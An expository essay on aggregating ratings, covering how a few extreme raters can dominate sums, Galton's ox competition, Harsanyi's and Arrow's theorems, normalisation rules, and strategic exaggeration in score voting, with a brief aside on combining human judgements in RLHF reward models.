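# Robust aggregation of ratings when a few extreme raters dominate the total

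## How a few extreme ratings can decide a total

Rating aggregation combines many people's ratings into a single score or ranking. A rating is a number or grade that one person gives an option on a stated scale, such as stars for a restaurant, marks for a gymnast, or points for a candidate. The simplest way to combine ratings is to add them. Dividing an option's sum by its number of raters gives the mean, or average. If everyone rates every option, the sum and the mean rank the options in the same order. The median is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted from lowest to highest. Range voting, also called score voting, is an election method in which voters score every candidate and the candidate with the highest total or average wins.

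Unlike a count of votes, a sum of ratings reflects how strongly each rater prefers one option to another. This is the appeal of adding ratings, but it also means that an extreme rater, someone whose scores are far from everyone else's, can outweigh several people who disagree only mildly. *Comparison of Three Voting Systems*, by the political scientist Steven Brams, gives an example with five voters, two candidates and a scale from 1 to 6.

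| | Score for A | Score for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 points for A |
| Voters 2 to 5, each | 1 | 2 | 1 point for B |
| Total of all five | 10 | 9 | 1 point for A |

A wins, though four of the five voters scored B higher. Voter 1 scored A five points above B, while the other four each scored B one point above A, so A's total is one point higher.

The result also depends on the numbers assigned to the grades. Suppose the six points stood for six words, from "bad" to "excellent", and the organisers had set the upper grades closer together, so that "excellent" counted 4 instead of 6. A would have had 8 points and B would have won, even if every rater had given the same grades. Dietrich and List (2026) say in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that, in general, averaging is meaningful only if the scale is not arbitrary. Temperature meets this condition, because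 averaging in Celsius and then converting to Fahrenheit gives the same answer as converting first. Earthquake severity does not meet it if nobody can say whether a linear or a logarithmic scale is right. It is not obvious whether a six-point scale for politicians is more like temperature or earthquake severity.

### How small the minority can be

Let R be the full width of the scale, which is 10 on a scale from 0 to 10. A share s of the raters gives A the top score and B the bottom one. Everybody else prefers B, by d points. Averaged over all raters, A gains sR from the first group and loses (1 − s)d to the second, so A has the higher total when

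sR > (1 − s)d, that is, when s > d / (R + d).

| Width of scale (R) | The majority's gap (d) | Share above which the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% |

The second row is Brams's election, where one voter in five, or 20%, is above the threshold. A sixth voter who sided with the majority would have tied the election at 11, and a seventh would have made B the winner. In the last row, ten people in a thousand are enough to decide the total.

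Only the ratio of d to R matters, so a longer scale does no harm by itself. If people who wrote 7 and 6 on the short scale write 70 and 60 on the long one, the threshold stays at 9%. The danger arises when some raters bunch their scores while others spread theirs. If the gaps differ within the majority, d can be their average. The first row is approval voting, where a voter can only approve of a candidate or not. There the formula reduces to majority rule among the voters who distinguish between the two candidates. This agrees with *The Paradox of Grading Systems* (Brams and Potthoff, 2015), which proves that with two grades, the candidate with the highest average is always the one whom more voters grade higher in each head-to-head comparison. With three or more grades, the candidate with the highest average can lose such a comparison, even with every voter but one grading the other candidate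 higher.

The formula assumes that all the extreme raters favour the same side, which is the worst case. In practice some may favour the other side, and opposing extreme ratings offset each other. If 5% of raters give B the full ten points over A, A's own extreme supporters need to make up a little over 13% of raters instead of 9%. The total depends on the surplus of extreme raters on one side, so the risk is lower where strong feelings run both ways but undiminished where only one side has organised.

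Some scales have no upper limit. A juror can propose any sum in damages, and someone guessing a weight can give any number. As R grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero, and one rater is enough. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves that on an unbounded scale, any single voter with nonzero weight can bring the mean to any chosen value, whatever the others report. For example, suppose ten raters have equal weight and nine of them average 5, for a total of 45. If the tenth wants the mean to be 50, all ten ratings must add up to 500, so the tenth reports 455.

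### Galton's cranks and Galton's ox

The English statistician Francis Galton objected to averaging in a 1907 letter to *Nature* titled "One Vote, One Value". He considered a jury setting damages and a committee deciding how much money to allot for some purpose, two cases that his biographer Karl Pearson describes in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. Each member has a figure in mind, and all should have equal authority. Pearson's chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes Galton's complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". If eleven jurors would award £100 and the twelfth £10,000, the average is £925, which eleven of the twelve think far too high.

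Galton wanted the median. His main reason was about votes: put any other figure to the jury and a majority will reject it, as too high or as too low. He added a second reason a month later, and it is close to the modern one. Striking out one value, as Galton (1907), in *Ballot Box*, pointed out, shifts the median by only half a place in the order, while in a small group it may shift the mean a great deal. (The median has failures of its own, which Galton did not discuss.)

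Between the two letters, Galton published the data that made the subject famous. At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence to guess the weight of an ox after it was slaughtered and dressed, with prizes for the best guesses. Galton borrowed the cards and threw out thirteen as defective or illegible, leaving 787. The median guess, according to his *Vox Populi* (1907), was 1,207 lb and the ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of 9 lb or 0.8%. A reader named Hooker then asked about the mean and estimated it from Galton's summary table at 1,196 lb. Galton, who had argued against the mean, calculated it from all the cards and replied that it was 1,197 lb, one pound less than the ox's weight.

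The mean did even better than that. Kenneth Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers in London and found two clerical errors. The organiser's letter gives the ox's weight as 1,197 lb, and the middle card of the 787 reads 1,208 lb. With these corrections, the median is 11 lb too high and the mean is exactly right.

In Galton's table, the extreme low guesses lay further from the median than the extreme high ones. The lowest 5% of guesses were at least 133 lb below the median, while the highest 5% began only 86 lb above it. These low guesses pulled the mean 11 lb below the median, to the true weight. Wallis adds that removing equal numbers of guesses from both ends, a common compromise between the mean and the median, would have increased the error.

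This result is weak evidence about means in general, because it comes from one ox and one crowd. Pearson also found that the midpoint between the two quartiles (the guesses a quarter of the way in from each end) was 1,199 lb, closer to the ox's weight than the median. More importantly, the competition gave almost nobody a reason to distort the result. Galton remarked that the fee kept practical jokers away and the prize made people try their best. Dietrich and List imagine a few visitors guessing zero or a million pounds. One extra guess of a million would have raised the mean to about 2,465 lb and moved the median by half a place in the ordered list of guesses.

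Galton still objected to the average in his memoirs of 1908, where he wrote that with it "unwisdom is given greater weight than wisdom". David Levy and Sandra Peart quote this in a dispute, printed in Overcoming Bias' *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?*, over James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, which tells the ox story with the mean as the crowd's answer. Levy and Peart accused Surowiecki of getting Galton wrong, and apologised when he pointed them to the letter in which Galton reports the mean. They kept to the narrower complaint that Galton never defended the mean.

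### Estimating a fact and settling a conflict

Galton could be right about juries even though the mean came closer than his rule to the weight of the ox, because estimating a fact is a different task from settling a conflict of interests or wishes. The ox had a known weight, so anyone can check which rule came closer. When a committee disagrees about how much to spend on a library, there is no true figure to check against. Dietrich and List make the same distinction between collective judgements that reflect what the members think and those that also track the truth.

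Galton's main argument belongs to the second job. He was defending the principle that each vote should count equally, and in his reply to Hooker he declined to argue about whether the median or the mean is better in general. The ox result therefore does little to weaken his advice to juries and committees. His point about majorities also isn't evidence about how to estimate an ox's weight, since a majority can be wrong about it.

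The meaning of an extreme score also depends on what the ratings are for. In an estimate, everyone is trying to find the same number, so a guess far from the rest is either an error or the work of someone who knows more than the others. How strongly the guesser feels is irrelevant. In a conflict, the organisers may want to learn how strongly people feel, and a score far from the others need not be an error. Many everyday ratings mix the two. A diner may give a restaurant one star because the kitchen is dirty or because they dislike chilli.

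### Four kinds of extreme rater

"Crank" is too coarse a word for voter 1 in Brams's example, because that voter's ratings of 6 and 1 could have come about in at least four ways.

Voter 1 may simply feel strongly. Perhaps A would keep open the only hospital Voter 1 can reach, while the other four voters slightly prefer B's manner. Electing A by total points is then arguably the right result, provided that one person's points measure the same thing as another's, which is a large assumption.

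Or voter 1 may feel no more strongly than anyone else but use the scale differently. Some people give sixes and ones freely, while others use only the middle scores. In a second example from Brams, two voters give A and B scores of 6 and 4, and three voters give them 2 and 3. A wins by 18 to 17, though three of the five voters prefer B. An organiser who suspects that voters use the scale differently can rescale everyone's scores so that each person's worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1 (range normalisation). B then wins by three to two. Such differences may matter less than expected when the raters are estimating a fact. Lyon and Morreau (2017), in *The wisdom of collective grading*, simulated a panel of experts who judge probabilities in words such as "likely", and found that differences in how the members understand the words do not always hurt the panel.

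In a third case, voter 1 likes A slightly better than B and exaggerates to make A win. Dietrich and List explain that averaging rewards this, because a panel member who thinks the others' estimates are too low can pull the average up by reporting more than he or she believes. If nine of ten people say 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the tenth thinks 60, an honest report from the tenth gives a mean of 51. Reporting 100 instead gives a mean of 55, which is closer to what the tenth person believes.

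Finally, voter 1 may be a malicious rater, such as a rival's employee or someone using a fake account, who wants a false result and whose ratings reflect no honest opinion of A or B. A voter who exaggerates still has a claim to some influence, as a real member of the group with a real preference, but a malicious rater has no such claim.

The ballot reads 6 and 1 in all four cases, and the total is 10 to 9, so an organiser cannot tell from the scores which case it is. The remedies also conflict. Strong feeling calls for no correction. A difference in habits calls for rescaling, but with two options rescaling gives every voter the same full gap, which turns the election into a plain majority vote and removes the hospital voter's strong feeling along with the other voter's habit. Exaggeration calls for a rule under which voters gain nothing by exaggerating. Malice calls for proof of identity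 or a cap on any single rater's influence, but a cap limits the hospital voter as much as the fake account. The organiser therefore has to decide, mostly from evidence outside the scores, which kind of extreme rater is common enough to design for.

Developers of AI systems face the same decision when they build a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. Those scores then steer the system's further training, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgements have to come from many people, because training takes far more of them than one person could supply and the finished system will serve people who want different things. These raters disagree, sometimes about a fact (is this answer correct?) and sometimes about what they want (is it too blunt?). A standard reward model still gives each output a single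 score, so fitting it to the judgements combines them even if nobody has chosen a rule for doing so. Raters commonly pick the better of two outputs instead of awarding points, and a formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores. Raters in such a system can't award a 6 or a 1, but a rater can still choose dishonestly or supply far more comparisons than anyone else.

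## Theorems on whether a sum of ratings measures welfare

In the 1930s many economists stopped measuring a society's welfare by adding its members' utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is for each person). They saw no scientific way to compare one person's utility with another's. Abram Bergson instead proposed a social-welfare function, a rule that turns individuals' preferences or utilities into one ranking of options for the group. The form of the rule depends on one's ethical views. In his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, John Harsanyi granted that the naive sum had not withstood the criticism, but argued that a few assumptions about risk justify adding utilities after all.

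### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi uses von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from choices between lotteries. Suppose a voter likes A best and C least, and we assign them utilities of 10 and 0. If she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C, then B has a utility of 9. The choice of 10 and 0 was arbitrary, so these utilities have no natural unit or zero.

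Expected utility theory is a set of consistency axioms for such choices. Anyone who obeys them ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability and then added up. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out Harsanyi's theorem with three premises:

1. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person obeys expected utility theory.
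2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys it too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall (the Pareto condition).

It follows that the overall value of an option x is a weighted sum of the individual utilities,

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b,

with a positive weight a for each person and a constant b that makes no difference to the ranking.

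A case with two people and three outcomes shows why. X gives them utilities of 1 and 0, Y gives them 0 and 1, and Z gives them both 0. Suppose X is worth 3 in the overall ranking, Y is worth 1 and Z is worth 0. A fourth option, W, gives the first person 0.5 and the second 0.3. A lottery with a 50% chance of X, a 30% chance of Y and a 20% chance of Z gives them the same expected utilities, so both people are indifferent between W and the lottery. By the third premise, W and the lottery are equally good overall. By the second, the lottery is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.8, so W is too. This is three times the first person's utility plus the second person's. Every other option that mixes the two people's interests gets its value in the same way.

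Critics have attacked the second premise most directly. Suppose it would be equally good overall to give a single kidney to Ann or to Bob. Expected utility theory then implies that a coin toss between them is no better than giving it to Ann outright, though many people think the toss is fairer. Peter Diamond made this objection in 1967. Greaves mentions opponents of the third premise. Some value equality for its own sake, and others point out that a group may agree on a gamble only because its members hold different factual beliefs, some of them wrong.

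The three premises do not determine the weights. In the example the weights were 3 and 1 because the overall ranking valued X at 3 and Y at 1. An overall ranking with those values swapped would also satisfy every premise, and so would one that gave the first person a weight of a thousand. The weights also depend on the units, since doubling the numbers used for the first person's utilities halves that person's weight without changing the overall ranking. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone decides how large one person's unit is compared with another's.

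Making that decision requires interpersonal comparability, the assumption that one person's unit of utility can be compared with another's. Harsanyi (2008), in the dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, says that a sum requires comparable differences in utility but not comparable levels, so we need to know how much each person gains but not how happy each was to begin with. He thought people make such comparisons all the time. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who asks which friend would enjoy it most has to estimate how a person with each friend's upbringing, experience and tastes would respond. The estimate may easily be wrong, especially across cultures, but Harsanyi denied that this makes it meaningless. He admitted that some cases are harder, such as when admirers of an esoteric art form claim great enjoyment and an outsider cannot tell whether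 they are deceiving themselves. Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends comparisons and suggests using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive as the unit.

Harsanyi's second argument does lead to equal weights. Imagine an observer who has an equal chance of turning out to be any member of society, with that member's circumstances and tastes. The observer's expected utility is the average of everyone's utility, so a self-interested observer picks the option with the highest average. But the observer has to weigh being Ann against being Bob, so the argument requires comparable units of utility from the start.

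### Whether a score on a ballot is a utility

Amartya Sen and John Weymark doubted that Harsanyi had defended adding up well-being at all. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe preferences between gambles, and they saw no reason why the same numbers should measure how well someone's life goes. Greaves replies that words like "well-being" had no exact numerical scale before decision theory supplied one. If so, Harsanyi picked one reasonable way of making a vague notion exact rather than confusing two quantities, and the remaining dispute is about words.

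Her reply helps Harsanyi more than it helps someone adding up ballots. A voter who scores three candidates 10, 9 and 0 has not thought about lotteries. If she would give up the second candidate for a 60% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the third, her ballot overstates the second candidate's utility by three points. Harsanyi's theorem applies to voters' utilities, so it supports adding up ballot scores only if the scores match those utilities. An organiser could check this by asking voters about gambles, but elections and rating sites don't.

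The Pareto condition may also fail in practice, since a decision-maker sometimes slightly overrules even a unanimous group. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) proves that if these violations are small, the decision-maker's utility u₀ is still close to a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose that u₀(x) is at least u₀(y) − ε whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y. Then some weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, is within ε/2 of u₀ for every option. Conversely, if u₀ is that close to such a sum, the decision-maker never overrules unanimity by more than ε.

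One of Nascimento's examples, with numbers filled in, has three prizes and two people. The first person wants prize 1 and the second wants anything but prize 1, so both are indifferent between prizes 2 and 3. The decision-maker values the three prizes at 0, 0.9 and 1, which violates unanimity by 0.1, the gap between prizes 2 and 3. A weighted sum with a weight of 0 on the first person and 0.95 on the second gives values of 0, 0.95 and 0.95, all within 0.05 of the decision-maker's. If the decision-maker valued prize 2 at 0, the violation would span the whole scale, and no weighted sum would be a useful approximation.

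The sum is therefore less fragile than the exact premises suggest. But Nascimento relaxes only the Pareto condition and still assumes that everyone obeys expected utility theory. Changing the unit of a person's utility still only changes that person's weight in the formula, so the result cannot determine how much an extreme rater should count.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow started from less information than Harsanyi. In his framework of 1951, each person submits a ranking of the options, with ties allowed, and a rule turns these rankings into a ranking for the group. Arrow wanted the rule to meet five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives in their standard form:

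- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- Nobody is a dictator, a person whose every strict preference becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five.

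Majority voting on each pair of options fails the second condition. If three voters rank the options xyz, yzx and zxy, majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. A proof of the theorem uses the same three rankings. A group is decisive if society ranks one option above another whenever all the group's members do. The whole society is decisive by the third condition. Suppose a decisive group is split into two parts, where the first part ranks xyz, the second ranks yzx, and everyone outside the group ranks zxy. Both parts prefer y to z, so society puts y above z. If society also puts x above z, the first part has prevailed alone, because nobody else prefers x to z. Otherwise z is at least level with x, so y is above x, and the second part has prevailed alone, because nobody else prefers y to x. Given independence, a part that can prevail alone on one pair can be shown to prevail on every pair,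 so one of the two parts is decisive. Repeating the split leads to a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

Arrow deliberately left strength of preference out of his framework because he thought it "seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to another's. His proof therefore doesn't cover rules that take ratings as inputs. If voters submit scores, and the group's ranking of x and y may depend on the scores for x and y, adding the scores satisfies all five conditions. The totals always form a ranking, a third option doesn't affect the totals for x and y, and the other voters can outvote any single voter. Ranking options by their median grade also satisfies the conditions, as the encyclopedia shows.

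Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information about utilities the most promising escape from Arrow's conclusion. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls it unnecessary and unnatural to read the theorem as a disturbing paradox, as economists usually do. Arrow said in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover ballots on which voters call candidates good or bad, and that such ballots change the nature of voting.

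### How separate rescaling brings the dictator back

Collecting numerical ratings is not enough to make their sum meaningful. In 1970 Sen extended Arrow's framework so that each person submits a utility for every option, and asked which features of those numbers are meaningful. If nobody knows how large one person's unit is, multiplying all of that person's utilities by ten loses no information. But it can change which option has the highest sum, so the same information can give contradictory answers.

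| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total | Total with rater 1's scores multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 68 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 62 |

If the unit means nothing, rater 1's opinion is the same in both cases, yet B wins the first count and A wins the second. Adding 20 to both of rater 1's scores would not change the winner, because both totals would rise by 20. Which option has the higher total therefore depends on the unit but not on the zero, which is Harsanyi's point about differences and levels.

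Sen proved that if each person's unit and zero can change separately without affecting the result, Arrow's other conditions still force a dictator, whether or not the rule is a sum. To see why, suppose a rater gives A 10, B 9 and C 0. Multiplying these scores by ten and subtracting 90 leaves A at 10 but moves B to 0 and C to −90. A rule that ignores units and zeros must treat the two sets of scores alike, even though the rater prefers A to B by only one point in the first set and by ten in the second.

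The position of C still shows that the preference is mild, because the gap between A and B is a tenth of the gap between A and C in both sets. A rule that used C could therefore recover some of the intensity, but independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids using C when the group compares A with B. The rule can use only the fact that this rater prefers A to B. The same is true for every other rater and pair, so the rule depends only on rankings, and Arrow's proof applies to it.

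So avoiding a dictator while keeping the other conditions requires assuming that something is comparable between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists several assumptions that suffice.

| Changes that leave the meaning of the numbers intact | What people's numbers then have in common | A rule that meets Arrow's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A separate change of unit and zero for each person | Nothing | None |
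| A separate change of zero for each person and one change of unit for all | The size of gains and losses | The sum of utilities |
| One order-preserving change for all | Levels of welfare | Maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off person does best |
| A separate order-preserving change for each person that keeps zero fixed | Whether someone is above or below zero | Choosing the option with the fewest people below zero, with one fixed person's preference to break ties |

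If gains and losses can be compared between people and the group treats its members alike, the sum is the only rule left. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers showed this in a 1977 theorem, which Claude Hillinger draws on in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting* (2005). Suppose option x gives two people 5 and 1, and option y gives them 2 and 4. Changing each person's zero makes no difference, so we can subtract 2 from the first person's numbers and 1 from the second's. Then x gives 3 and 0, and y gives 0 and 3. A rule that treats people alike and judges options only by the utilities they bring must rank x and y equally, which matches their original totals of 6 and 6. An option that gives 5.5 and 1.5 is better than x for both people, so it beats x and therefore also beats y, whose total is lower.

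If the units are comparable, this makes the case for adding ratings much stronger than it might seem from Brams's example of a voter who outweighs four others.

### Rescaling to the best and worst option

An organiser who does not trust the raters' units can use range normalisation, which rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 before adding them up. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens (1999) called this rule relative utilitarianism and derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, applied to preferences over lotteries. Multiplying one rater's scores by ten does not change the result, so by Sen's theorem the rule must violate some other condition. It violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

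Suppose two raters give A 10, B 9 and C 0, and a third gives A 0, B 10 and C 5. Rescaling changes the first two raters' scores to A 1, B 0.9 and C 0, and the third's to A 0, B 1 and C 0.5, so B beats A by 2.8 to 2. If C withdraws, B becomes the worst option for the first two raters and drops to 0, while the third rater's scores for A and B don't change. A then beats B by 2 to 1, although no rater has changed their mind about either.

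Arrow used almost the same example in his book to show that adding normalised utilities is "extremely unsatisfactory". C was never going to win, so on his view its presence should not decide between the other two. The method also gives power to whoever draws up the list of options. In this example, a supporter of B would want C on the ballot even with no hope of C winning.

However, C's presence showed that the first two raters hardly distinguish between A and B compared with how much they dislike C. The scores lose this information when C withdraws. The result with C also agrees with the raw total, in which B leads A by 28 to 20 with or without C. An organiser could take each person's best and worst options from a fixed list instead of the current ballot. If a candidate then withdrew, the other candidates' scores would not change, but somebody has to choose the list, and that choice affects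 how much each person counts.

Range normalisation also assumes that reaching one's best option is worth the same to everyone. The encyclopedia's article on social choice reports Daniel Hausman's argument that this is not obviously fair, since some people have more expensive tastes than others. One person may be satisfied with cheap food and another only with caviar, but the rule gives both a 1 when they get what they want. Normalised ratings also don't show how much the hospital voter has at stake.

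Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord (2020) favour a different normalisation. They rescale each person's scores to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from that person's own mean. The extremes alone no longer set the scale, because every option contributes to the variance. They argue that this is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. (Either method has a further difficulty when raters score different items, as on a website.)

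Variance normalisation also reverses the result for the same three raters. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 4.5 for each of the first two raters and 4.1 for the third. Their gaps between A and B shrink to 0.22, 0.22 and 2.45, so B leads by about 2.0. Without C, every rater has a gap of exactly 2, and A leads by 2.

| Rule | Result with C on the ballot | Result without C |
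|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | B, 28 to 20 | B, 28 to 20 |
| Sum after range normalisation | B, 2.8 to 2 | A, 2 to 1 |
| Sum after variance normalisation | B, by about 2.0 | A, by 2 |

Variance normalisation gives single-minded raters more influence than range normalisation does. Suppose a ballot has ten options. One rater gives a favourite 10 and the other nine options 0, while another gives five options 10 and five options 0. Range normalisation gives both raters a gap of 1 between liked and disliked options. Under variance normalisation the first rater's gap is 3.3 and the second's is 2, so three single-minded raters can outweigh four opponents who like half the ballot. With 101 options, the gap for a rater with one favourite would be about 10. This seems fair if an equal say means an equal budget that people may concentrate on one option, but it is a drawback for an organiser who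 mainly fears a small bloc with a single cause.

Neither method restores majority rule, because with C on the ballot, one of the three raters overrules the other two. Rescaling removes the influence a rater gains by using large numbers, but not the influence gained by rating A and B far apart when others rate them close together.

### When the strong feeling is real

The discussion so far treats a large gap as suspect, but one person might really gain far more than anyone else, even when everyone's utility is measured correctly. Robert Nozick imagined such a being, the utility monster, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Whatever other people give up, the monster gains more utility from it than they lose. Maximising the sum would therefore require them to give up everything. Nozick took this as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right policy maximises total utility.

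Utilitarians can reply that people already accept the underlying principle in ordinary cases. The friend who would enjoy the concert most should get the ticket, and a patient in agony should be treated before one with a sore thumb. Counting these interests equally would ignore something that matters to the people concerned. Utilitarians can add that the monster seems outrageous because nobody can really imagine a creature whose experience is worth that of thousands of people, so intuitions about it are poor evidence. Real people differ from one another much less than that. The reply is convincing for the hospital voter, but less convincing as a defence of the principle without limit. One can accept that stronger interests count for more and still deny that a large enough gain to one person justifies any loss to everybody else.

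If gains and losses are comparable and nothing else is, d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem leaves the sum as the only rule. Blocking the monster therefore requires either giving up one of the theorem's conditions or using more information, such as how well off people are. Prioritarianism, for example, adds up a function of utility that rises more slowly at higher levels, such as the square root. If the monster rises from 0 to 10,000 while 200 people each fall from 1 to 0, the plain sum favours the monster by 10,000 to 200, but the sum of square roots favours the 200 people by 200 to 100. A large enough monster would still win, and the square root makes sense only if everyone's utility has a meaningful zero as well as a common unit.

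Maximin compares options by the welfare of their worst-off person. This prevents a utility monster from dominating the comparison, but it creates the opposite problem, because a tiny improvement for the worst-off person outweighs any loss to thousands who remain better off.

The Nash product, another alternative, multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them, with each person's utility measured from a chosen zero point. John Nash proposed it in 1950 for bargaining between two parties, where the zero is what each party gets if the talks fail. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every option's product by ten, so the ranking stays the same and the utilities need no common unit. Sen's theorem does not rule out the product, because each person's zero must stay fixed. Shifting a zero can change the winner. In the table below, one rater gives A 8 and B 4, and the other gives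 A 2 and B 5.

| | Sum for A | Sum for B | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as given | 10 | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| Second rater's scores multiplied by ten | 28 | 54 | 160 | 200 |
| Ten points added to each of the second rater's scores | 20 | 19 | 96 | 60 |

The winner by sum changes in the second row, and the winner by product changes in the third. Whether the product is an improvement on the sum depends on whether an organiser knows more about people's zeros than about their units. In a negotiation, the zero can be the outcome if the parties walk away, which both of them know. A five-star scale has no natural zero, so an organiser who uses the product and scores the stars from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 may get a different winner from the same ballots.

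Very large gains count for much less in a product than in a sum. If the utility monster's utility rises ten-thousandfold, the product still falls if fourteen other people each lose half of theirs, because halving a number fourteen times divides it by 16,384. But the product is very sensitive to values near zero. Suppose option A gives three people 10, 10 and 0, and option B gives each of them 1. A's product is 0 and B's is 1, so the third person has vetoed A. A veto is sensible in a negotiation that any party can leave. With ratings, it lets anyone block an option by rating it zero, which would make the problem of extreme raters worse.

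### Hillinger's case for utilitarian voting

Hillinger argues that economists should not have applied Arrow's framework to voting. He points out that voting methods in use take in numbers and produce numbers, whereas Arrow's rules take in rankings. Even an ordinary election, in which each voter marks one name, is a scoring system with the odd restriction that the voter may give a 1 to only one candidate and must give the rest 0. He compares this with sorting a pile of sticks into those longer and those shorter than a metre, under a rule that only one may be called longer. Lifting the restriction gives approval voting, and adding more grades gives range voting. Hillinger calls the whole family utilitarian voting.

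Hillinger also appeals to practice outside politics. Teachers mark pupils, firms survey their customers and pollsters measure the popularity of politicians by collecting scores on a fixed scale and averaging them. Nobody would require a teacher with thirty pupils to give each a different mark from 1 to 30. In his view, the economists' old argument that science cannot compare one person's gains with another's concerned what economists may recommend as experts, and has no bearing on how voters should combine their own judgements. Any decision that is not unanimous helps some people and hurts others, so the group is implicitly comparing gains and losses.

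He also uses the fixed scale to answer Arrow's example of the disappearing option. The scores in that example changed because Arrow rescaled each person's utilities to fit the available options. If voters use a scale that doesn't depend on those options, they give x the same score whether or not z is on the ballot, so the totals satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Hillinger is right that Arrow's theorem does not rule out adding up scores, but his argument establishes less about welfare. A shared scale makes two voters' scores comparable as numbers, but it does not show that a 9 means the same to both. Hillinger states as a separate condition that scores can be interpreted as the voters' utilities. His version of the argument from ignorance also relies on this condition. Delegates who do not know how they will vote in future elections would choose the rule with the highest average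 score only if an outcome that one voter scores 8 benefits that voter more than an outcome scored 7 benefits any other voter. According to the encyclopedia's article on Arrow, Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if voters may have very different thresholds for awarding grades, the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies again.

Hillinger also claims that, with consistent scoring, the winner on total score would win every two-candidate contest. This is true if the same scores decide those contests, but not if each voter votes for the candidate they scored higher, as Brams's five voters showed. Hillinger concedes that voters in a two-candidate contest have a strong incentive to use the whole scale, whether or not their scores are then honest. If they do, they are applying range normalisation themselves, and C's withdrawal can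 change the winner from B to A even under a rule that adds up the scores as written.

He leaves the choice of scale to experiment but prefers the three grades −1, 0 and 1. This scale limits the influence of extreme raters, because anyone who distinguishes between two candidates must rate them either 1 or 2 points apart. Among voters who do distinguish, a minority therefore needs more than a third of the votes to overrule the majority, whereas about 9% can be enough on a scale from 0 to 10. The drawback is that three grades give the hospital voter almost no way to report that one election matters far more to her than to her neighbours.

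## Theorems on strategic exaggeration

Adding ratings measures welfare only if people's scores match their utilities, and a voter who knows the counting rule may get a better result by giving other scores. With two candidates, anyone who prefers B to A, however slightly, helps B most by giving B the top score and A the bottom one. If the four mild voters in Brams's example had done this, B would have won by 25 to 10. The election would have become a majority vote, as it does when an organiser rescales the scores.

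### Why middle scores are wasted

Suppose voters in a large election score candidates from 0 to 10, and one voter values A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0. She should give A 10 and C 0, but her best score for B depends on which candidates are likely to finish close together. An extra point for B matters only if B is almost level with another candidate for first place. It could then leave her 4 points worse off by electing B instead of A, or 6 points better off by electing B instead of C.

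Say she thinks a close finish has a 50% chance of being between A and B, a 30% chance of being between B and C, and a 20% chance of being between A and C. The value of each point for B is then proportional to

0.5 × (6 − 10) + 0.3 × (6 − 0) = −0.2.

Each point she gives B hurts her slightly, so she should give it 0. If the first two chances were both 40%, the result would be +0.8 and she should give B 10. In a large election one ballot barely changes these chances, so the tenth point is worth as much as the first, and her honest score of 6 is never better than both extremes.

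The same calculation works for any number of candidates. If pᵢⱼ is the chance that a close finish is between i and j, and uᵢ is the voter's utility from i, she should give i the top score when the sum of pᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ) over all rivals j is positive, and the bottom score when it is negative. A voter who thinks every pair is equally likely to be in a close finish should give the top score to each candidate she values above her average for all the candidates. That average is 5.3 here, so B would get 10. B's score still carries some information about intensity, because it shows whether she values B above or below her average, but it doesn't show by how much.

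Sometimes a voter's best ballot scores one candidate above another she prefers. Suppose a voter prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to S, and is sure that any close finish will be either between P and Q or between R and S. She should give P and R the top score and Q and S the bottom one, although she prefers Q to R.

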